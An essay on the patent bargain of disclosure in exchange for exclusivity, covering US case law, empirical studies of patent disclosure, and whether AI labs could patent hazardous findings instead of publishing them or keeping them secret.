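# The patent bargain: disclosure for exclusivity in debates on AI openness and AI inventions

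## What a patent gives and what it asks in return

A patent is a government grant that lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, today about twenty years. The right holds even against people who came up with the same invention on their own. Judges and lawyers often justify the grant as an exchange, called the patent bargain, in which the inventor tells the public how the invention works and the state gives the inventor temporary exclusivity.

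Two debates about artificial intelligence draw on the patent bargain. One is about whether AI companies could patent research findings that they now publish or keep secret, including findings that would be dangerous if misused. The other is about law professor Ryan Abbott's argument that inventions made by AI should be patentable because their owners will otherwise hide them. The strength of the arguments in both debates depends a good deal on the exact terms of the bargain.

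### One invention, three routes

Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a way to train a neural network to the usual standard with half the computing power. The company can publish the method, keep it as a trade secret, or patent it.

If the company publishes, everybody learns the method and may use it for good. A rival who had found the same method independently can keep using it but can no longer patent it. Under section 102 of the US Patent Act, which the Supreme Court set out in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), nobody can patent something that an earlier printed publication anywhere in the world already describes. Congress has since rewritten the section but kept that rule. Some firms publish so that no competitor can later patent the method and stop them using it, which lawyers call defensive publication. Publishing does nothing against a patent application that a rival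 has already filed, and somebody else may still patent a real improvement on the published method.

A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects against theft and breach of confidence for as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Only the employees and business partners who need the method learn it, and the company decides who uses it. Protection has no fixed term. It might last fifty years or end next month, because the law does not stop a competitor from discovering the method independently or from buying the product and working out the process. An independent discoverer may use the method, publish it or apply for a patent on it. If the rival gets a patent, US law gives the first company a defence against an infringement claim, provided it had been using the method commercially for at least a year before the rival filed.

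With a patent, anybody who cares to read the document learns the method, but for the life of the patent only the company and those it licenses may use it in the countries where the patent is in force. A rival who finds the trick independently has to stop or pay. (This assumes that the patent office grants the patent at all. Examiners and courts reject some software methods as "abstract ideas", a risk that the law blog Written Description lists, in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), among the reasons AI firms may prefer secrecy.)

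The company cannot start with secrecy and switch to a patent once the secret begins to leak. In *Pfaff v. Wells Electronics Inc* (1998), the Supreme Court held Wayne Pfaff's patent on a computer chip socket invalid because he had applied too late. US law gave him a year from the first commercial offer. Texas Instruments had ordered 30,100 of his sockets by April 8, 1981, and he applied on April 19, 1982, at least eleven days after the deadline. The Court quoted the judge Learned Hand, who wrote that an inventor must be content with "either secrecy, or legal monopoly". An AI company that had spent two years selling access to models trained by its secret method would probably have lost its chance at a patent in the same way.

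### The terms

Section 112 of the US Patent Act sets out the inventor's side of the bargain. An application must describe the invention, and how to make and use it, in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms", so that a person skilled in the field could make and use it too. This is called the enablement requirement, and Congress has imposed something like it since the first Patent Act in 1790.

Section 112 also contains a written description requirement, which the USPTO, the US patent office, treats as separate from enablement. Applicants must show that they possessed the invention on the day they filed. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes the general principle as a bar on speculative patents, under which nobody may claim what they had not yet recognised and possessed.

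Other countries ask for much the same. Article 29 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to demand a disclosure "sufficiently clear and complete" for a skilled person to carry out the invention, and WIPO found that most national laws follow that wording closely. Article 29 also allows members to make inventors disclose the best mode, which is the best way they know to carry out the invention. US law still requires this, but since 2011 courts cannot invalidate a patent because the inventor left the best mode out, so an inventor who discloses an adequate version and withholds the best one runs little risk.

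A patent meets the enablement requirement if its instructions work, even if the inventor cannot explain why they work or has not built a finished product. When Alexander Graham Bell applied for his telephone patent, his apparatus had never carried speech that a listener could clearly understand. The Supreme Court upheld the patent anyway because a good mechanic could build a working telephone from the description.

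This matters for a worry that Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal raised in 2025. They point out that nobody fully understands the internal logic of many neural networks, so applicants may be unable to disclose AI-related inventions properly and may give up on patents. A patent lawyer might reply that if the invention is a molecule that an AI found, the applicant has to teach chemists how to make it, and how the software found it mostly doesn't matter. A training method can also be described as a series of steps. The difficulty is more serious when the applicant claims the trained network itself, whose behaviour depends on an enormous list of numbers. Two of the remedies that Bonadio and colleagues discuss are cryptographic proofs that a hidden model performs as the applicant promises, and confidential deposits of the model with the patent office. Either might satisfy an examiner, but the public would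 still not have the model, and the bargain is supposed to give the public the knowledge.

In return, the inventor gets a right that ends 20 years after the US filing date under section 154 of the Patent Act. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, explains that TRIPS requires all members to provide at least 20 years from filing. Older US cases refer to 17 years because the term then ran from the date of grant. The term now runs from filing, but the right to exclude starts only when the patent issues, so every year of examination shortens the period of exclusivity.

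Disclosure usually comes before the patent. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, whether or not they eventually grant a patent, so an applicant can disclose a method and get no patent for it. Under 35 USC 122, the US office does not publish an application that is no longer pending, so an applicant can prevent publication by withdrawing in time. Nor does it publish an application under a secrecy order, which the government uses for national security. The USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* explains that applicants can also ask for no publication at 18 months if they certify that they will not file in any country that publishes at that point. The text then becomes public only if the patent issues. A company that files only in the United States can therefore try for a patent and keep the method secret if the office refuses, but it gives up any right to stop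 people abroad from using the method.

### Claiming more than one teaches

The claims at the end of a patent define what other people may not do, and applicants want them to be as broad as possible. The Supreme Court considered broad claims in *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al* (2023). Amgen and Sanofi had each developed and patented an antibody that lowers cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Amgen then obtained two more patents, with claims covering every antibody that binds to certain spots on the protein and blocks it. It had listed the amino acid sequences of 26 of these antibodies, but the whole class might have included millions.

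For the rest, Amgen offered scientists two methods. One was to generate a range of antibodies and test which ones worked. The other was to take an antibody known to work, swap some of its amino acids for similar ones, and test the result. The Court unanimously dismissed these as "little more than two research assignments" and held the claims invalid. *Supreme Court rules invalid Amgen's patent on cholesterol-lowering drug* (Fraser, 2023) quotes the Court's summary of the rule: "The more one claims, the more one must enable." In 1854 the Court had also rejected Samuel Morse's claim to every use of electric current for printing characters at a distance, because he had described only his own telegraph.

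An applicant does not have to describe every variant. A few examples can be enough if the patent also identifies a general quality that makes the whole class work. The patent may also leave readers a reasonable amount of experimenting to do. The company with the cheaper training method could therefore claim its own procedure and close variants, but not every way of training a network at half the cost.

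### Paying for the invention or paying for the secret

The patent bargain combines two theories, that patents reward invention and that they encourage disclosure, and the U.S. Supreme Court tends to state them together. In *Universal Oil v. Globe Oil* (1944), the Court wrote that the United States offers its monopoly "[a]s a reward for inventions and to encourage their disclosure". It called disclosure the quid pro quo and said it serves two purposes. Skilled people must be able to practise the invention once the patent expires, and competitors must be able to see in the meantime what they must avoid. In *Pfaff*, the Court again described a bargain that "encourages both the creation and the public disclosure" of new technology.

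According to the reward theory, patents encourage people to invent. Research is expensive and copying is often cheap, so without exclusivity a copier could undercut the inventor, and fewer people would invent. According to the disclosure theory, the invention would exist anyway, but its owner would keep it secret, so the law grants exclusivity in exchange for disclosure.

The two theories make different assumptions about a world without patents, so a case can be strong on one and weak on the other. Clinical trials for a new drug are very expensive, so the reward argument is strong, but the public gains little from disclosure of the formula because chemists can generally work out what is in a pill. The cheaper training method is closer to the reverse. The company saves on its own computing bill whether or not it can exclude anybody, so it probably would have done the research anyway, and it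 can hide the result fairly easily. If there is a good case for patenting the method, it is mostly about disclosure, and it depends heavily on whether patents bring out knowledge that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

### Why the Court let secrecy compete

The issue in Kewanee was whether states could protect trade secrets when patents are meant to encourage disclosure. Harshaw Chemical had spent over a million dollars learning to grow large synthetic crystals for detecting radiation, and by 1966 it could make one 17 inches across, the first of that size. It did not patent its processes and relied instead on confidentiality agreements with its staff. Some of them left and formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which was founded in August 1969 and had grown its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970. Harshaw's parent company sued under Ohio's trade secret law. An appeals court rejected the claim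 because it found that the state law conflicted with federal patent law, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

Chief Justice Burger divided inventions into three groups by how patentable they were. When the owner knows an invention cannot qualify for a patent, he reasoned, removing trade secret protection would not produce any disclosure. When the owner is unsure, most will apply anyway to get the stronger right, and pushing the rest to apply would lead to invalid patents. The third group was clearly patentable inventions, for which the public most wants the bargain struck. Burger thought the chance that an inventor would pass up a patent here was "remote indeed", because trade secret law gives weaker protection and secrets get out through theft, loose talk, reverse engineering and independent discovery. If an inventor did occasionally choose secrecy, little harm would follow, because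 somebody else would probably make the same discovery soon.

The Court offered no figures for how often firms choose secrecy, and the facts of the case did not fit its prediction well. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought Harshaw's process was almost certainly patentable, yet Harshaw had chosen secrecy and was now getting a permanent injunction against its former employees, whereas a patent would have lasted 17 years. Justice Marshall had "no doubt" that trade secret law sometimes keeps inventors out of the patent system. He still agreed with the result because he read the patent laws as an offer, and thought Congress had not meant to force inventors to accept it by removing trade secret protection.

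How well secrecy works depends on the invention. A competitor can buy a mechanical device and take it apart, but a process that runs inside the owner's own building gets out mainly through people, as Harshaw's did. Written Description argues that many AI techniques are easy to keep secret. It also credits Ken Corsello with the point that if outsiders cannot readily work out an algorithm, its owner will probably struggle to detect anybody infringing a patent on it. So the inventions that are easiest to hide are often those for which a patent is worth least. Burger's reassurance about independent discovery also raises a problem for the disclosure theory. If somebody else would have found the method in a couple of years, the public grants two decades of exclusivity to get it roughly a couple of years sooner.

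### What the patent holder and the reader may do

Under 35 USC 154, a patent gives its owner only a "right to exclude others", not permission to use the invention. If one company patents a training method and another patents an improvement that only works on top of it, neither can use the improvement without a licence from the other. Ordinary regulation also applies. A patent on a drug does not entitle anybody to sell it, and a patent on an AI technique would not exempt its owner from a law restricting that technique.

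The reader of a patent, by contrast, has the knowledge but not the permission to use it. Anyone in the world can read the published document, learn the method and look for something better. But the patent forbids using the method "for whatever purpose", as the Court put it in Kewanee, and a process patent also covers selling or importing products made with the process. The owner can enforce the patent only in the courts of the countries that granted it, and only against people the owner can identify and sue. The published knowledge remains available everywhere, even if the patent lapses or a court strikes it down.

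## Whether patents bring out knowledge that would have stayed secret

An inventor who can choose between a patent and secrecy will presumably choose whichever is more profitable, which is a problem for the disclosure theory. Inventors will want patents on inventions that rivals could copy by taking the product apart, so the public grants twenty years of exclusivity for knowledge it would soon have had anyway. If an inventor can hide how an invention works for decades, secrecy will probably be worth more than a patent, so the public rarely gets the knowledge that would otherwise stay secret longest.

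Opponents of patents made much the same objection in the nineteenth century, according to a 1950 history by the economists Fritz Machlup and Edith Penrose. Devlin (2010) gives a modern version in *The Misunderstood Function of Disclosure in Patent Law*, arguing that people mostly patent "self-revealing" inventions, which anybody who buys the product can work out. Devlin cites Mark Lemley on how often patented inventions can be reverse engineered, and Katherine Strandburg on industrial processes, which the finished product does not reveal. The law professor Benjamin Roin concluded in 2005 that patent disclosures do little to help one firm build on another's research.

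Devlin still supports patents, but as a reward for inventing and selling things that are easy to copy, with disclosure as a side benefit. He would refuse them for methods that a business uses internally and would have developed anyway to cut costs. The cheaper method of training a neural network from the previous section closely fits that description. By Devlin's reasoning, the public would lose more from the exclusivity than it would gain from the disclosure.

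### When secrecy pays better

A hypothetical example shows how strong the objection is. Suppose an invention earns its owner v a year for as long as nobody else can use it, and the owner discounts future income at a rate r. If the owner keeps the invention secret, it leaks or somebody rediscovers it at a yearly rate λ, so the secret lasts 1/λ years on average. If the owner patents it, the patent is enforceable with probability θ and then earns v a year for T years. An unenforceable patent earns nothing, because the owner has disclosed the method and cannot stop others from using it.

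Value of secrecy = v / (r + λ)

Value of a patent = θv(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

In the first formula, the risk of losing the secret works like an extra discount on future income. The bracket in the second reduces the value of a perpetual income to the value of T years of that income. With r = 0.1 and T = 20, a patent that is certain to hold up is worth about 8.65v.

| Average life of the secret | λ | Value of secrecy | A patent pays better if θ is above |
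|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 1.67v | 0.19 |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 5.00v | 0.58 |
| 50 years | 0.02 | 8.33v | 0.96 |

An owner should accept even a doubtful patent on a secret likely to last two years, but only a nearly certain one on a secret likely to last fifty. This illustrates the selection objection, but the objection does not hold in every case. If θ is 0.9, patenting is the better choice for any secret likely to last less than about 35 years. For a secret near that limit, the public can read the method decades early and use it freely about fifteen years early. If θ is 0.5, the limit drops to between seven and eight years. If the application is published at 18 months, the public can then read a seven-year secret about five and a half years sooner but must wait about thirteen years longer to use it freely.

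If infringement is hard to detect because rivals would run the method inside their own data centres, θ might be only 0.1. The patent would then be worth about 0.86v, and secrecy would be worth more in every row of the table. The owner would patent the method only if it was likely to stay secret for less than a year.

The example leaves out fees, the delay before grant, and rivals' ability to design around the patent using what they learn from reading it. All of these make a patent less attractive than it appears in the table. The example also leaves out the chance that a rival patents the same method first, which makes secrecy less attractive.

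### Reasons to patent a secret anyway

Some inventors do patent things they could have kept secret, and Devlin offers several explanations. Large technology companies collect patents to bargain with each other and to answer lawsuits, so a patent can be useful even if its owner never expects to catch anyone using the method. A small firm that depends on one invention may not want to risk relying on secrecy. Patents also help with marketing. In fast-moving fields, someone else is likely to find the same thing and patent it. That last motive has weakened since Devlin wrote, because in 2011 Congress widened the defence for companies that were already using a method commercially. Devlin thinks all this happens only "at the margin", and doubts that it would ever lead Coca-Cola to patent its formula.

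These motives bring out some knowledge, though not necessarily in a useful form. A company seeking a bargaining chip wants broad claims and has no particular interest in explaining the invention well.

Other scholars defend disclosure more directly. In 2003, Vincenzo Denicolò and Luigi Franzoni built a formal model in which encouraging disclosure alone justifies granting patents. This kind of argument requires that inventors could otherwise have kept their inventions secret and that patents are attractive enough to make them disclose. The second condition is doubtful for hidden processes. Jeanne Fromer, a law professor, accepts that many patents are hard to read but sees that as a reason to improve them, since later inventors need the information.

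Rantanen's *Peripheral Disclosure* considers disclosures outside the patent document that would not happen without a patent. Once a company has filed, for example, its engineers can describe the method at a conference or to a possible customer with less fear of losing it. There is some evidence that publication helps in this way. Hegde and Luo's *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that licensing delays in the biomedical industry fell by about ten months on average after the United States began publishing most applications at 18 months. But a licensing deal may pass the know-how only to the licensee.

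### Whether researchers learn from patents

Even if patents draw out secrets, the public gains only if somebody can learn from them. Chien complains in *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure* that the average patent is full of legalese and vague language. Some lawyers would also rather engineers did not read patents at all, because US courts can triple the damages against a company that infringes knowingly.

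Ouellette (2012), in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?*, tested these claims by surveying 211 nanotechnology researchers. In a summary for IPWatchdog (2013), Ouellette reported that 64% had read patents, and that 60% of those looking for scientific information found something useful. Only three of the 211 seemed to avoid patents for fear of triple damages. One respondent trusted patents more than journal articles, saying that academics "purposely remove essential steps" from their papers. However, only 38% of the readers thought the patents they had read were reproducible, and reproducibility is roughly what the enablement requirement is supposed to guarantee.

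That survey covered one field, and its respondents were judging patents from memory. *Patents, what are they good for?* (Resende Ferreira, Ricetto and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 421 chemists in Brazil and found similar views. Fewer than half consulted patents, but 92% of those who did considered them a relevant source, while also criticising the technical detail. Ouellette thinks the reason to have a patent system is to encourage people to create and commercialise inventions. She does not conclude that disclosure justifies the system, and thinks the useful question is how much disclosure to require.

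Surveys cannot show whether reading patents leads to more inventing. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) tested this in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* using the opening of patent libraries. Before the internet, Americans had to visit the patent office near Washington or one of a few designated libraries to search full patent documents. There were 20 of these libraries in 1975, and the office then set out to open at least one in every state, which it achieved in 1997. Each new library made patents easier to read in its area without changing anyone's exclusive rights, so the study could separate the effect of reading from that of exclusivity.

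Furman and colleagues compared areas around new patent libraries with areas around other libraries in the same state that held government documents. Patenting within 15 miles of a new patent library rose by 8 to 20%, depending on the specification, and the effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles. It was strongest in chemistry, where patents tend to be specific. Most of the extra patents used words that were new to the area but already familiar in patents elsewhere, as one would expect if local inventors were picking up distant ideas. Libraries applied for the status, so librarians who foresaw a local boom could have biased the result, but they would have had to predict the place, the year and the right kind of technology. The 2018 working paper by Furman, Nagler and Watzinger also found that the boost disappeared once the internet arrived, as it should have if access was the cause.

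Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied the US move to publishing patent applications after 18 months. The change covered applications filed from 29 November 2000. Before it, the US office published nothing until it granted the patent. They matched 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003 with "twin" applications for the same inventions in Europe, where publication at 18 months was already the rule. After the change, the US patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, and the early citations arrived at least a quarter sooner. Very similar inventions became less common, which suggests that firms were wasting less effort on duplicate research. Firms whose patents were published about an additional 16 months sooner because of the change raised their research spending by about 4%.

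In the published version of their study, Hegde and colleagues (2023) estimate an average acceleration of about a year and a half, which is a modest gain. Because the European twin was already public, the study partly measured how much more visible an invention becomes when the local patent office publishes it. Citations are also an imperfect record of learning, since examiners add some of them. Still, the results from two quite different research designs agree, and they make it hard to believe that nobody learns anything from patents.

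### Whether patents draw out secrets

The library and publication studies test whether disclosure helps readers. They cannot establish whether patents lead inventors to disclose what they would otherwise have kept secret, because they include only inventions whose owners had already decided to apply. Neither study can show what those inventors would have done without patents, or how many others chose not to apply.

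One result from Hegde and colleagues bears indirectly on the question. Overall US patenting rose by about 6% after the change, so earlier publication did not drive many inventors into secrecy. But applicants who gave up foreign protection could opt out of early publication, and the inventors who minded disclosure most may never have applied for patents, even before the change.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied government-imposed secrecy. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, including ones covering radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all of the orders at once in November 1945, so an application filed in 1940 could spend years under an order, while one filed in 1945 spent only months. Gross compared the two groups, using other patents of the same age and type as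 a baseline. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The gap came mainly from inventions that other people filed three or four years afterwards, which suggests that longer secrecy reduced follow-on work.

The orders also kept the inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents spread through other patents and books only after 1945. This is weak evidence against the selection objection, since it shows that people had applied to patent inventions that could stay hidden for years. But these owners faced prison for talking and often could not sell the product, so their situation was very different from that of an ordinary firm guarding a trade secret while it trades.

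Firms that received many orders later moved their patenting into other technologies, and some temporarily stopped patenting. Gross cannot be sure whether they invented less or hid more, though he leans towards the first explanation because small firms reacted most. To settle this, a researcher would need to count the inventions that firms kept secret, which is very difficult. The evidence that disclosed knowledge is useful is therefore much stronger than the evidence that patents caused its disclosure.

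### What a reader learns from an AI patent

In *Patenting the Unexplained*, Seymore (2019) argues that readers learn less from patents than they could because the law does not require inventors to explain why their inventions work. Readers have to find that explanation elsewhere, and for a neural network there may be no other source.

Often, though, the company knows what the reader is missing. Written Description lists training data, model weights (the numbers that a network learns in training), code and fine-tuning information as better suited to secrecy than to patents. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that people overstate technical opacity. They are writing about regulation of automated decisions, but their point also applies to patent disclosure, since a developer who cannot explain a model can still describe the characteristics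 of its training data and the main design choices.

Patent offices do not seem to press applicants very hard on the quality of their disclosures. Ouellette and Reinecke (2026), in *Examining Patent Disclosures*, found that examiners and courts concentrate on whether an invention is new and largely overlook whether the instructions are usable or scientifically credible. Scientific peer reviewers regularly catch faulty methods and data analysis, but patent examiners have little time, limited training and weak incentives to look for them. Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues found that some examiners are markedly more lenient about disclosure than others and grant patents with worse disclosures.

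AI tools could make this worse by writing the patents. In a test described in Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers had such tools draft specifications, the part of a patent that describes the invention, for real and hypothetical technologies. The drafts were often good enough for the scrutiny examiners now apply, even when they did not meet scientific standards. Masur and Ouellette (2025), in *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law*, warn that people who have invented nothing could use gaps in the rules to get exclusivity without giving anything in return. The public would then be worse off than under secrecy, since a bad patent can block a later inventor who actually develops the technology.

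### Asking for more disclosure

Ebrahim, in *Professor Tabrez Ebrahim on Artificial Intelligence Inventions*, wants fuller disclosure when an inventor has used AI to produce the invention. He proposes incentives for applicants who explain more and a data deposit requirement. Bonadio and colleagues discuss two options besides the cryptographic proofs and confidential deposits described earlier. Applicants could keep detailed logs of how they built the model and let independent auditors inspect them in confidence, or they could publish a simple model, such as a decision tree, that roughly imitates the original. The simple model might help readers understand how the system behaves, but nobody could rebuild the original from it.

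A deposit would be more useful to readers if it eventually became public. US patent law already works this way for microorganisms that an inventor cannot adequately describe in words. The inventor deposits a sample, and others can generally obtain it once the patent issues. An AI company would be much less willing to deposit its weights on those terms, because weights are easy to copy and the company may never find out who is running them.

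That reluctance is the main difficulty with compulsory proposals. In the constructed example, suppose a stricter rule helped rivals design around the patent and so cut its yearly earnings by 30%. The owner of a ten-year secret would then patent only if θ were above 0.83, instead of 0.58, and more owners would choose secrecy. The remaining patents would be more informative, but there would be fewer of them, and the missing ones would mostly be those whose disclosure the public needed most. Seymore avoids this by making the extra disclosure optional. Inventors could still get a patent on today's terms, and those who also explained how and why the invention works would get certain advantages. The idea is sensible, although the companies with the most valuable secrets would presumably choose not to disclose more.

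### Patenting one part and hiding the rest

A company can patent some parts of a product and keep others secret. The company with the cheaper training method could patent the sequence of steps and keep as trade secrets its data, its weights and the settings it found through expensive trial and error. The published steps would have to work without the secret material, but they would not have to work as well as the company's own version.

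The selection objection then applies within a single product. Features that customers can see, or that rivals will probably rediscover, are good candidates for a patent. Cofone and Strandburg note that automated decision systems can be nearly impossible to reverse engineer because of the way companies deploy them, so secrecy will be more profitable for many of the remaining parts. The company has to choose which parts to patent and which to keep secret before the patent office publishes the application. When the patent expires, anybody may use the patented steps, but they have no legal right to the data or the settings.

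## Patents as a middle path for AI labs with hazardous findings

So far, the company with the cheaper training method has only had to decide whether a patent or secrecy pays better. Suppose it also worries that the method is dangerous, because halving the cost of training would let more people build powerful systems that they cannot control or intend to misuse. The method is then an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread can cause harm. The company does not want to publish it, but it may be uneasy about hiding it from everyone outside the company.

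A patent looks like a possible compromise. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Open publication spreads dangerous methods to anybody who wants to use them.
2. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking what a lab is doing and from helping to make it safe.
3. A patent lets everybody read the method while its owner decides who may use it.
4. So a lab that patents a hazardous method can get outside scrutiny without letting everybody use the method.

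### Who has made the argument

Explicit defences of the whole argument are rare. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give patents as an example of balancing transparency with protection of a company's property. They also point to drug companies, which report on their trials and regulatory progress while patents protect their products. But they are writing about what AI companies should tell investors, insurers and regulators about risk. They want companies to report risk categories, compliance milestones and safeguards without revealing their algorithms. A patent on a training method, by contrast, would reveal the algorithm and need not mention the risks.

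Cofone and Strandburg contrast the patent bargain with trade secrecy, which they think companies invoke too freely to avoid explaining how they screen job applicants or borrowers. They propose disclosing different information, in stages, to the people a system evaluates, the general public and competitors. They do not suggest patenting dangerous methods. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) argues that complete openness and complete secrecy would both be very bad for advanced AI. As a compromise, she proposes deciding separately how open to be with papers, data and code, and she does not mention patents.

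The most explicit proposal is a forum post, *Patent Trolling to Save the World*, whose author admits to knowing almost nothing about patent law. It proposes that someone who fears a technology could invent it first, patent it and sue anyone who uses it. One example is FlashAttention, a faster way of doing a central calculation in language models. The post suggests that if an activist had patented it, AI would have been slower and less profitable, and fewer people would have worked on AI.

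This strategy covers only half of the middle path, because the author wanted to block use and had not considered disclosure. A commenter pointed out that patents make inventions public, and that big technology companies protect themselves from patent suits by building up patents of their own. Lawsuits might therefore push AI labs to patent, and so disclose, inventions they now keep secret. The author replied that this had changed their mind about using the strategy against AI risk.

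### Knowing a method and racing with it

Some findings are dangerous as soon as the wrong person understands them. Suppose a lab discovers a cheap way to strip the safety training out of a freely available model, so that it will help with a biological weapon. The threat of a patent suit will not deter someone planning mass murder. A patent is worse than secrecy for a finding like this, because the patent office will publish the instructions in a free, searchable database.

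Other findings do harm mainly through competition. Bostrom (2017) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness about code and science could make the race to advanced AI closer. A developer might then be able to win only by skipping any safety method that slows development or reduces performance. The cheaper training method mostly belongs in this group. The rivals are companies with money and legal departments, so a patent could slow them down, at least in principle.

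A lab cannot easily get that protection without publishing usable instructions for the method, because a court may well strike down a patent for lack of enablement if it leaves out the dangerous details. Another commenter on *Patent Trolling to Save the World* suggested patenting many ideas without doing the research, since US law does not require a working version. But a patent on an idea that nobody has worked out is likely to be a "research assignment" of the kind the Supreme Court rejected in Amgen's case.

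The patent office may also publish the application well before it grants the patent, unless the lab gives up foreign patents and opts out of early publication. In the meantime, anyone can read the method, and the lab has no patent to enforce against those who use it.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) stresses that disclosure is irreversible, whereas a lab that withholds a finding can release it later. A lab that is unsure of a finding's danger therefore has a reason to wait. Conjecture, an AI safety company, goes further in its 2022 policy on information hazards. It presumes that a new technique for training networks faster is hazardous, and it also tries to hide its interest in techniques that others have already published, because that interest could draw attention to them. A patent application in a lab's name would make such an interest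 public.

### Stopping people from using it

Even if the harm is purely commercial and the lab gets its patent, it still has to find out who is using the method. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines*, who holds a few software patents, thought this was the main obstacle, because a patent on a form of learning would be practically useless if OpenAI used it secretly. In the earlier numerical example, the same difficulty made a patent worth less than almost any secret. Patents on applications that customers can see are easier to enforce, but the commenter doubted that a safety organisation would be especially good at predicting which applications will matter.

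Enforcement is also slow. The commenter expected a patent owner to get mostly licence fees, and to need years of litigation to stop anyone from using the invention, by which time a fast AI race might be over. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a US patent owner who wins in court does not automatically get an order to stop the infringement. An owner who sells nothing and wants the method off the market has a harder time getting one. A commenter on *Patent Trolling to Save the World* guessed that an activist patent holder would need hundreds of millions of dollars to change the labs' behaviour.

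A patent does not let a lab block every user. Calvin and Leung (2020) explain in *Who owns artificial intelligence* that the US government can use a patented invention without permission, and that the owner can then claim only payment at a market rate. A lab therefore could not rely on a patent to keep the US government from using a surveillance technique.

Freilich (2023) argues that many of the patent system's faults may matter little in practice, because owners under-enforce their patents and people routinely infringe them without consequence. She thinks this is changing as AI-driven analysis makes patents cheaper to find and enforce. That should help patent owners when outsiders can inspect a product, but I doubt it would help much with a private training run.

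The strategy looks better outside AI. *Patent Trolling to Save the World* also describes a hypothetical animal lover who patents the battery cage and refuses to license it to farms for twenty years. A large egg farm cannot easily hide its cages, and reading how to build a cage harms nobody.

### What outsiders would learn

The complaint about secrecy is partly justified. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* says that labs place long embargoes on even their safety research. It accepts information hazards as a legitimate reason to withhold work, but calls for better ways to distinguish these cases from hoarding.

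A patent would only partly help safety researchers. They often want to test a system, which they cannot do by reading about how a company trained it. If they tried the patented method themselves, they might infringe the patent. Calvin and Leung note that the EU has a research exemption for academics while the US has none. The owner could give safety researchers a free licence, but it could also show them the method under a confidentiality agreement, without disclosing it to everyone else. The patent also need not include the model's weights or training data, which researchers may need most to judge how dangerous the finished model is.

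If the finding is itself a safety technique, exclusivity is mostly a drawback. Bostrom says openness about safety techniques seems "unambiguously good", as long as it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. A lab that finds a better way to control its models should want its rivals to copy the method, so defensive publication makes more sense than a patent.

### Whether patenting makes labs more open

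Bostrom mentions in a note that pursuing patents can conflict with openness. Patents require publication, but a lab may hide work in progress until it is ready to patent. Calvin and Leung cite him for a stronger claim, that companies might share less research in case someone else uses their intermediate results to patent first. That motive is plausible, but it does not appear in his note. Most countries outside the US also give inventors little or no time to file after they publish, so a lab that wants foreign patents has to keep its work private until it has applied.

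Calvin and Leung describe three ways in which AI patenting might develop. In one, open research continues, and companies keep publishing while collecting patents to deter lawsuits. Calvin and Leung quote a Google patent lawyer who called this "mutually assured destruction". In 2014, Google, Amazon and Facebook asked the Supreme Court to make abstract software patents harder to get, though they held many software patents themselves.

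Calvin and Leung suggest that IBM, which has many AI patents and a struggling main business, might break the truce by suing its rivals. Patent trolls might also sue, since they own patents but make no products and so have little to fear from a countersuit. More lawsuits would follow, and labs would publish less, partly because a paper describing a patented method could serve as evidence of infringement. Companies could instead form patent pools, licensing their patents to one another to reduce the risk of litigation.

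Some labs have since become more secretive even without a patent war. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress, as Wasil and colleagues report. A lab with that motive has no reason to want the disclosure that a patent requires.

### When the government keeps the application secret

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention if it thinks disclosure would be "detrimental to national security". The Federation of American Scientists (2018) explains that such a secrecy order also blocks the patent, and that the government had not released the criteria it was using. An order lasts one year, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*, but the government can renew it a year at a time.

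According to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal 2024, up from 6,155 a year earlier. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. The Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of the new orders. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gives a later total of 6,543 and says that only 18 orders in fiscal 2025 went to inventors whose work had no government connection. I have more confidence in the 2024 figures.

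Unlike an ordinary patent, a secrecy order can keep a dangerous method from readers. But while the order lasts, the public gets no disclosure and the inventor gets no exclusivity. A lab cannot count on getting one, because the government decides and outsiders do not know whether a training method would qualify. An order would also stop the lab from choosing which safety researchers to show the method to. The wartime orders described earlier seem to have reduced follow-on inventions, which was a drawback for most technologies but would be the aim for a hazardous method.

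### Controlling who learns it, and when

Conjecture marks each of its projects as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Staff may discuss a private project with particular groups, such as another safety organisation, and a public one with anybody. Technical work that could conceivably advance AI capabilities is secret by default. A private project can become public only if everybody working on it and a strong majority of the trusted outsiders they consult agree.

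The company justifies its short lists by calculating the chance of a leak. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is a 74% chance that nobody leaks. If each has a 95% chance, the chance that nobody leaks drops to 21%. With a published patent, the chance of secrecy is zero because anyone can read it. The policy can let a few outside researchers learn of a finding without making it public, but it depends heavily on people's reputations and does nothing to stop a rival who makes the same discovery.

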